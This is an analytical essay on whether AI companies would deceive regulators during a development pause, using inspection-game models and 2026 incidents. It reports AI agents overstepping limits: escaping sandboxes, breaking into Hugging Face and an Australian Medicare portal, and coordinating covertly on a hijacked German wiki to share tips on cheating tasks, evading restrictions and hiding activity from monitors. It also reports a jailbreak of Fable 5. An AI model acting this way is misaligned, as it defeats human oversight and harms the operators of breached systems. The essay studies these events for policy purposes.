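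Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. These are fair answers to Rolfes. Anthropic can't have adopted a position for this year's share sale if it already held it years ago, and stopping a training run costs money, unlike writing an essay. Stosz's criticism also only partly fits OpenAI, which has publicly called for CAISI to have more resources. None of the critics identified a false statement, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, had nearly the opposite complaint from Rolfes. He thinks the danger is real and that the companies' talk weakens the political will to address it.

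A regulator would find exaggeration harder to punish than a false report about chips, because nobody can easily prove that a company that reported a 20% chance of disaster privately believed it was 5%. But the regulator can ask for the test results behind the estimate, and if the claim is about a competitor, it can inspect that competitor.

### How likely detection has to be

Call the gain from a successful deception G, and the probability that someone discovers and proves it p. If that happens, the company pays a penalty F and suffers other losses L, such as departing customers, a lower share price or a longer pause. Suppose that it also forfeits the gain. The deception then pays on average when

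(1 − p)G > p(F + L).

Rearranging this gives the detection probability needed to deter it:

p = G / (G + F + L).

Suppose a hidden training run is worth $6 billion to a company if it goes undetected. If it is detected, the company pays a $1 billion fine and loses another $3 billion in other ways. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. If the probability is only 40%, the company's expected profit from hiding the run is 0.6 × $6 billion − 0.4 × $4 billion, or $2 billion.

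In this example, improving detection reduces the company's expected profit much more than raising the fine does. Increasing the detection probability by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, cuts expected profit by $400 million, while increasing the fine by a tenth cuts it by $40 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also ranks detection above fines for data protection law, but uses a slightly different condition. In its model, a firm complies only if complying costs less than p(F + L), so a firm that breaks the law keeps what it saved even after the regulator catches it.

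That condition may describe a pause better than mine does. A regulator can make a company delete a model, but it can't make the researchers forget what they learned from training it. If the company in the example kept the whole $6 billion whatever happened, it would profit even if detection were certain, because it could lose only $4 billion. Some of the gain would probably survive detection in practice, and the regulator would need to set the penalty with that in mind. (What the law currently allows it to charge is a matter for a later section.)

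Repeated inspections raise the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an auditor who checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. With those odds, three inspections would be enough to deter the hidden training run, but one would be far too few. A frontier pause might end before the third annual audit, though, so the regulator would have to visit every few months. The regulator would also have to keep the company from predicting what inspectors will check.

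A company can sometimes pass a set of safety tests using only models that fail it. Suppose the pass mark is 60 on each of two tests. One model scores 90 and 40, and another scores 40 and 90. If the company sends each question to one of the two at random, its service averages 65 on both tests and passes. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study rules under which a company pays to enter the market and its test results determine what it may charge. They prove that such rules can't both keep out every company that fails the requirement and leave room for every company that meets it unless every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. A checklist of separate requirements usually doesn't meet this condition.

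### Why a bigger fine may not reduce cheating

So far I have treated the detection probability as fixed. But a regulator chooses how often to inspect, based partly on how much cheating it expects. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argued that people who ignore this reach the wrong conclusion about penalties. Game theorists had been studying such contests since their work on arms control in the 1960s, a history Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) recount in *Inspection games*.

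The simplest version has one company and one regulator. The table uses the $6 billion example and lists the company's payoff first. Inspecting subtracts 1 unit from the regulator's payoff, catching a cheat adds 5, and an inspection always finds any cheating.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company cheats | −4, +4 | +6, 0 |
| Company complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

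If the regulator always inspected, the company would never cheat, and the regulator would be wasting its money. If the regulator then stopped inspecting, the company would start cheating. In equilibrium, each side therefore randomizes at a rate that makes the other indifferent between its two options. Inspecting lowers the regulator's payoff by 1 and finding cheating raises it by 5, so the regulator is indifferent when the company cheats 1/5, or 20%, of the time. The company is indifferent when the regulator inspects 60% of the time, which is the detection probability from the earlier formula.

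If the fine rises from $1 billion to $11 billion, the company would lose $14 billion instead of $4 billion, so an inspection rate of 6/20, or 30%, is enough to keep it indifferent. But the regulator's payoffs haven't changed, so the company still cheats 20% of the time. The higher fine may deter cheating at first, but then the regulator inspects less and cheating returns to its old level. Reducing cheating permanently requires changing the regulator's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection, for example, would bring the rate of cheating down to 10%. Tsebelis applies this to regulated industries as well as to speeding drivers. He also points out that higher penalties let an authority monitor less often.

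*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models one AI system auditing another as a similar game, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites research in which rewarding inspectors changed the rate of violations in unexpected directions, so paying inspectors for each cheat they catch may not reduce cheating.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Both sides choose without seeing what the other has chosen. The company would rather comply than cheat if it will be inspected, and the regulator would rather not inspect a company that is complying. The size of the fine doesn't affect how much the regulator wants to catch a cheating company. The regulator can also inspect less whenever cheating falls.

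The last of these matters most for a pause, because a law could take that freedom away. If a statute required inspections 65% of the time, the company in the table would never gain by cheating. With the $11 billion fine, a required rate of 35% would be enough. Tsebelis argued that an authority that moves first would still want to relax once people obeyed. That is a reasonable description of a police force deciding where to patrol, but it applies much less to an auditor whom the law has permanently placed inside a company.

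Tsebelis's evidence for the paradox was that earlier studies had failed to establish a clear effect of penalties on crime, which is weak support for the claim that there is none. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, replied that his result holds only in some cases. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered with two more complicated games that gave the same result. More recently, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. High penalties suppressed crime in most of their simulations, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from crime. Penalties in between worked least well. I doubt this carries over to a pause, because a company wouldn't know which of its rivals had cheated successfully and so couldn't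 copy them.

### What a company's words and silence reveal

Inspections won't verify everything a company tells the regulator or reveal everything it withholds. Suppose a company has privately scored a model's safety from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (safe), and the regulator considers every score equally likely. How much can the regulator learn from what the company says if it knows what the company wants?

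Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can check it and making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that when the better-informed side can offer only cheap talk, it reports, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose the regulator wants to set the permitted pace of development equal to a safety score from 0 to 100, and the company always wants the pace 10 points higher. If the regulator believed exact scores, the company would add 10 to its own, so the regulator can't rely on exact scores. But the company can credibly say whether its score is above or below 30. The regulator then sets the pace at the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65. A company with a score of 25 would like a pace of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it tells the truth.

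If the company wanted a pace at least 25 points higher than the regulator did, nothing it said would be informative. So a regulator can learn something from a bare assurance that a model is safe if the company broadly shares the regulator's aims, but not if the company wants to go as fast as possible whatever the risk.

The regulator can learn much more when the company has results that others can verify, such as a complete record of the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces research on verifiable information to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who assumed that people can withhold information but can't lie about it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom considered a salesman and found that buyers assume any information he withholds is unfavourable to his product.

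Suppose the regulator assumed that any company withholding its safety test score had the average score of 50. Every company with a score above 50 would then publish it. The unpublished scores would now average 25, so companies above 25 would publish too, and so on until only those with the very worst scores had anything to gain from silence. A regulator who knows that a company has run a test can therefore treat a missing result as a failure, even without the power to demand the result.

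This breaks down if the regulator doesn't know whether the company has a result, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 75% chance that the company has run the test. A silent company may then be hiding a bad score or may have nothing to report. Companies with scores above about 33 publish, and those with lower scores keep quiet. Half of the silent companies have no result and the other half have scores below that threshold, but the regulator treats them all as if they had scored 33, including a company that scored 5.

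If the regulator were 96% sure that the company had run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 17. So a duty to run a particular test by a particular date would reveal more bad results, even if the company kept the right not to publish them. Without such a duty, a company has a reason to keep its testing informal and leave few records, so that outsiders can't tell an unreported result from a test it never ran.

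### How growing compute makes cheating more tempting

The incentive to cheat can also change during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. Both stop capability research, but they keep acquiring chips, and compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore makes faster progress. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. After a year of honest pausing it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. By then the gap between the countries' models hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

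Gan gives each country an invented payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side finds out and resumes racing. So successful cheating gains 0.7 and discovery costs 1.5. The earlier formula gives a required detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, which is Gan's figure too. (This is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that tried it anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.)

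If monitoring starts out just good enough to make cheating no better than honesty, and nobody improves it, the chance of discovering a programme in time falls to about 17% after two years. The average payoff from cheating then rises from 2.5 to about 2.8, because the cheat is more likely to win the same prize, while the payoff from honesty stays at 2.5.

To keep up, the countries have to roughly double their monitoring over the two years. In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months before monitoring costs them more than they gain from it. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If the countries also committed to matching, verified safety research, it could last 25.5 months at the original monitoring cost, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could last only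 10.9 months.

These dates don't apply to companies under a government order. The countries in the game can refuse the agreement, and they stop cooperating when monitoring costs too much. A company can't opt out of the law, and the government could fine it for cheating, which neither country can do to the other. Gan also says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of two of the main values behind the payoffs. But the time to respond should shrink for companies too, perhaps more severely, because rivals with similar resources catch up faster. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A regulator would therefore have to inspect more often as the pause went on, or stop companies from adding chips.

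### Whether companies would mislead by default

This means that companies will mislead the regulator if the gain is large enough and the chance of detection low enough. It doesn't establish the LessWrong commenter's claim that they will do so "by default", and several things discourage them from misleading.

A company will still need things from the regulator after the pause, such as approval for new models, government contracts and a say in future rules, and these are easier to get if officials believe it. In the $6 billion example, if the company expects ten later decisions in which its credibility is worth $500 million each, losing that credibility adds $5 billion to L and lowers the required detection probability from 60% to 40%. Gan likewise notes that repeated renewals could make an agreement easier to sustain. But future dealings deter lying only if the company expects them to matter.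 The person interviewed in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* calls the reward for defecting "insanely large" for anyone who seeks power. A company that believed a secret model would put it permanently ahead of everyone, including the government, wouldn't worry much about its reputation with officials.

Staff who favour a slowdown make deception riskier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes two OpenAI researchers who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao compared the coming rapid growth in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Neither seems likely to help hide a training run, though signing a statement is much easier than reporting one's employer. If 50 people had to know about the run and each had an independent 2% chance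 of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%, which is enough to deter the company in the example. With only ten people, it would be 18%. A company that wanted to cheat would therefore keep the group small and choose its members carefully, so a very large secret project should at least be difficult.

A company may also sincerely want a pause that binds everyone, yet have a reason to cheat once it begins. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that pacing development as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest", and that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. I think he may well mean it, but that doesn't show that OpenAI would obey a pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the situation, every company prefers a pause that all of them obey to a race, but each does best by cheating while the others obey.

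A company's incentives are different if it would rather comply than cheat as long as its rivals comply. It might prefer this because it fears a catastrophe from its own secret model, or because a discovered breach would restart the race. Such a company only needs to be confident that its rivals are complying, so inspecting them well would keep it honest almost as well as inspecting the company itself. A call for a pause doesn't show outsiders whether a company is of this kind or plans to cheat. The two might disagree about how to verify the pause, since a company that planned to cheat would want strict inspections for its rivals and some way around them for itself.

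The commenter's claim is most convincing for omissions. A false statement about a training run leaves evidence and can lead to a penalty, but a company that never mentions a more efficient training method may not be breaking any rule. In the example, if the fine were zero and the other losses came to only $1 billion, the regulator would need an 86% chance of discovering the omission to deter it. Many employees could also keep quiet about such a method without feeling that they had deceived anyone.

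## What companies told governments about their failures in 2026

No AI company has yet had to report to a regulator under a pause order. The closest evidence is what companies told governments in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems or took over websites. In each case the company could find out things about its models that officials couldn't, and it had reasons not to disclose them. The table lists the incidents in the order they began, with Meta's last because its date is unknown.

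| What happened | When the company knew | When authorities learned | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests | Unknown, but by July 30 | Unknown | July 30 | Anthropic |
| May: Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but by late September | Unknown; the case surfaced in press reports |
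| From May: OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters; perhaps by June | Unknown, but the European Commission had a report by September 7 | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| June 18, US time: an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | By August 12 | OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10 | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
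| July: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | By July 21, though its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5 | In July, when Hugging Face told the FBI; whether OpenAI told any agency is unknown | July, with OpenAI's part following on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Unknown date: Meta's agents caused a breach | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but by September 10 | Meta |

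Google's and Meta's cases are the hardest to assess. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions the Gemini breaches in two sentences and calls them the first known case of their kind, although Anthropic's breaches date back to April. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* covers Meta's case in a single clause. Neither article explains what the company knew or whom it told.

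The table can include only incidents that somebody disclosed, so a company that never noticed its breaches, or hid them, has no row. OpenAI's three rows don't show that it is less honest than the others. Outsiders could find its agents' messages because the agents left them on public websites, and the company also searched its own old records. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So even at OpenAI, the public knows the details of only a small share of the incidents. Breaches of a pause would be even harder to count, because a secret training run wouldn't leave messages on public websites.

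### The German wiki

Starting in May, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The researchers who discovered this think OpenAI had given the agents hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. The agents found ways to post anyway and shared tips for cheating on their tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions, and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts that made them had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

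The public learned of this on September 4 from Reuters. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and had kept it secret while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. They attributed this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Four people told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at this wider pattern of behaviour but had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

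There is also some circumstantial evidence about when OpenAI knew. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably found the messages and shut the agents down. According to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, the researchers suggest that the company knew by June. If so, it had been silent for at least two months when Reuters published.

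OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it in advance. OpenAI also said that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report on that breach. It said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. In response to the most serious allegation, it said, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

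This denial is narrower than the allegation. Reuters had reported resistance from several people inside the company, including the lawyers, but the denial covers only the lawyers. It also doesn't address whether officials had decided to keep quiet. Nolan describes the allegation more strongly than Reuters did, as executives pressing staff to stay silent.

OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5. The company classed it as misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases it had already shared. By contrast, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported the company's argument that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI didn't immediately answer questions about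 what it had known or why it had waited for the Reuters story.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, since the Hugging Face breach harmed another company's security while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. That is fair, but the wiki also belonged to someone. Helmut Leitner, who hosts it, told Reuters that its operator had spent hours cleaning up and that OpenAI hadn't been in touch. The category matters because a company ought to warn the victim of a security incident, but can wait to disclose a research finding until its researchers are ready to publish. During a pause, a company that categorised its own incidents could also choose how soon the regulator heard about them.

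The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI filed before September 4, it told the Commission about an incident that it was keeping from the public and apparently from the US Congress. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether this had happened. If OpenAI filed afterwards, the Commission may well have learned of the incident from the press. (Whether the law required a report is a separate question.) In either case, reporting a "serious incident" fits awkwardly with treating the episode as an ordinary research finding.

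OpenAI's agents turned out to have used other sites besides the wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reported on September 9 that six groups of investigators had each looked for the same agents elsewhere. One group counted 18 new sites and another 23. OpenAI didn't say how many sites its agents had used or why it had kept quiet for months. It said that it had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". This may be true, but Hugging Face was the worst incident anyone knew of, and a great deal of unauthorised activity could be less serious than that.

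On September 5, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misalignment within weeks. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, with reports on six cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, but it is better than having no rule because outsiders can now compare what the company does with what it said it would do.

### What lawmakers asked

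The first formal demands came from the states. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face breach. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including everything about when it discovered the breach and any earlier break-ins by its models, and warned that courts could punish it for failing to do so. The states were assuming that OpenAI had the evidence and that they would need it intact. They also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were safe to run. On the same day, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on, among other things, why it hadn't noticed the breach sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee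 Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

A week later, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led letters to OpenAI and Anthropic that 51 House Democrats signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the letter to OpenAI, the lawmakers asked whether the company had monitored the agents during the Hugging Face breach, whether models under test ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, and whether those models had ever disabled or evaded its controls (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

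OpenAI replied on August 31, referring Casar to a talk it had given at a security conference, a blog post, an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems), and technical reports by two other companies. These revealed that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and that some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged in its own technical report that it had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

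Casar called the reply insufficient. Casar (2026) lists nine matters on which he says OpenAI didn't answer him, including:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission from a training or test environment
- how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of these events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone
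- whether monitoring systems had stopped working in earlier tests because something had disconnected them, as news reports claimed
- how dangerous OpenAI had judged the models to be under its own safety framework, and whether it had the matching safeguards in place before the test
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach

A regulator running a pause would need answers to very similar questions. According to Casar, OpenAI touched on the first question in a footnote that mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing them or saying how many there were. The wiki episode began in May and the Medicare breach happened in June, so the footnote may refer to either or both.

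Australian documents show that OpenAI knew more than this when it replied. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, nearly three weeks earlier. An agent hacking a foreign government's website was plainly the kind of event Casar was asking about, and an answer meant to inform him would have mentioned it. OpenAI might argue that the breach fell outside his second question because a model under test isn't "in use inside the company".

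*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), says Anthropic left the same question unanswered. Casar had asked how often in the past year an internal Anthropic model had acted outside its container, whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public about those events, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions and had withheld the logs he requested. He gave OpenAI and Anthropic until September 15 to answer.

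These are the complaints of a politician who wants stricter regulation, and others describe the replies a little differently. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided some logs on August 31, a week late, whereas Casar wrote that it had failed to release them. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) A company may also have a good reason not to release raw logs, since others could learn from them how to carry out the same attack, but this wouldn't explain its refusal to give a number.

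Two senators wrote to Altman on September 9, after the news about the wiki (Blumenthal, 2026). They asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents were using other sites, why it hadn't disclosed this, and when it had informed its board's safety committee. They also asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

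Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into OpenAI with 16 questions. He complained that the company had redacted important details about the main model in the attack, and said it had let the tests continue despite knowing that the agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the outside assessment he relied on hadn't determined when OpenAI learned of the misbehavior. Congress still lacked this basic fact seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

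Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again on October 29, mainly about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. They also raised another apparent omission, writing that OpenAI's August 31 reply didn't mention warnings from two employees. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their account, which draws on The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face breach, the two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

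All of these letters are weaker than a regulator's order. A company that ignores a letter from members of Congress, unlike one that ignores a subpoena, risks little besides bad publicity. Companies would probably answer more fully if the law required it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they wanted government oversight, and the letters were an easy chance to show what they would tell an overseer.

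### False statements, omissions, delays and ignorance

Nobody has proved that any of these companies told a government something false. OpenAI's denial about its lawyers comes closest, because it seems to contradict four of Reuters' sources. Both accounts could still be accurate, since a lawyer could oppose a wider investigation without discouraging one into the wiki itself. Anthropic had to correct a statement about its breaches, but the original made the company look worse than the correction did. It first said that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have revealed the problem sooner. It later said that it did have real-time monitoring, but hadn't set it up to catch this kind of event because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

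The wiki incident is the clearest omission, and the only one with direct evidence of intent. Reuters' sources described officials who knew about it and kept it quiet while the company was already in trouble. But the sources are unnamed, and OpenAI may honestly have regarded the incident as another example of misalignment. That explanation is less plausible for the August 31 reply, because Casar had asked directly about models acting outside their limits. OpenAI left something out of that reply, but the reply doesn't show whether anyone decided to hide it or its drafters wrote only about Hugging Face.

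OpenAI was slow both to discover the Medicare breach and to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI found this only after reviewing the records of billions of test and training runs, and had documented it by August 12. It then waited about four weeks, until September 10, to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. By then 12 weeks had passed since the breach, and OpenAI had apparently been unaware of it for nearly eight of them.

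OpenAI said it had spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then sent its warning to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The email called the problem a security vulnerability, which suggests a flaw OpenAI had noticed rather than something its model had done. But it also explained that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. An official who read to the end would have understood what had happened, so OpenAI's handling of the warning looks more like carelessness than an attempt to conceal the incident.

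The government was slow as well. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to see the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement, so OpenAI wasn't solely responsible for the delay in telling the public.

On October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected parties immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support laws that make breach reporting compulsory. The company had already asked Congress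 for national rules that include incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A company that planned to keep hiding incidents would have little reason to ask for such rules, unless it expected to help write them.

OpenAI didn't connect the Hugging Face breach to its own tests until Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI disputes parts of Reuters' account of how it found out but hasn't specified which, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. Fortune (2026) also concluded that OpenAI apparently hadn't known. Anthropic's three breaches went back to April, and it disclosed them at the end of July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Neither company appears to have detected the intrusions as they happened. Maurice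 Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, said of Anthropic, "It seems like they weren't even looking."

Some of OpenAI's ignorance was avoidable. Its agents first got past its internet boundary on May 26, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity twice before the attack, but OpenAI continued the tests. If the lawmakers' account of the staff warnings is right, executives also knew that monitoring was poor and accepted this to move faster. They don't seem to have wanted to mislead anyone, but a company can't tell officials what happened in tests it was unable to monitor.

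The evidence supports a weaker claim than the LessWrong commenter's that companies will actively try to mislead. OpenAI told governments late and told them less than it knew, and Anthropic, by Casar's account, answered incompletely. But the longest delay that can be dated, eight weeks for the Medicare breach, came mostly from a company not knowing what its own model had done, so punishing every lie might not have shortened it.

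### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It had made the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will handle dangerous models. Semafor reported that under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

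Changing a published policy openly isn't deception, and a company that no longer means to keep a promise ought to say so. But the change shows how little a regulator can rely on a voluntary pledge, since the company can rewrite it before ever having to act on it. The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on unreleased models at Anthropic and its rivals. The change doesn't show that Anthropic would disobey a government order to pause, because an order that stopped every company would remove the competitive reason for the exception.

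Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its October share filing also disclosed the delay in training a powerful model. The filing is stronger evidence because a company that lies to investors can face legal action. But both accounts come from Anthropic, and no outsider appears to have confirmed that the work stopped.

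OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in August to add safety measures. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. It also set teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, and they escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said that it had fixed these flaws and restarted on October 1.

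The company published these unflattering results but carefully limited its reassurance. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the tests revealed no way of getting online that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that agents could exploit with some effort.

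Outsiders checked only part of this. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. No one outside the company appears to have confirmed when training stopped, how much of it stopped, or whether the models were safe enough for it to resume.

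OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. Six days later, the 20 House Democrats asked it to keep its pause in place until there was independent oversight, apparently referring to the pause that had ended four weeks earlier.

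## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government came closest to ordering a pause on June 12, 2026, when it issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Officials acted within a day of hearing about a problem, and Anthropic then spent 18 days persuading them to relent.

### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that look dangerous. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source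 close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had found a way past its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it was possible to strip away the model's guardrails.

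By Anthropic's account, officials gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on June 12 to take both models down, and it didn't. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

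The order was about foreign nationals, but it cut off Americans too because of how export controls work. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so blocking users abroad wasn't enough. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Peter Swire, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Scientific American that this may have been exactly what the administration wanted.

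The order halted the use of two released models but not the development of new ones. Anthropic could still train their successor and sell its older models. Lutnick's letter, as Bloomberg quoted it, also left American employees free to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for the company's own research. But it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using or working on the models, which may have slowed some research as a side effect.

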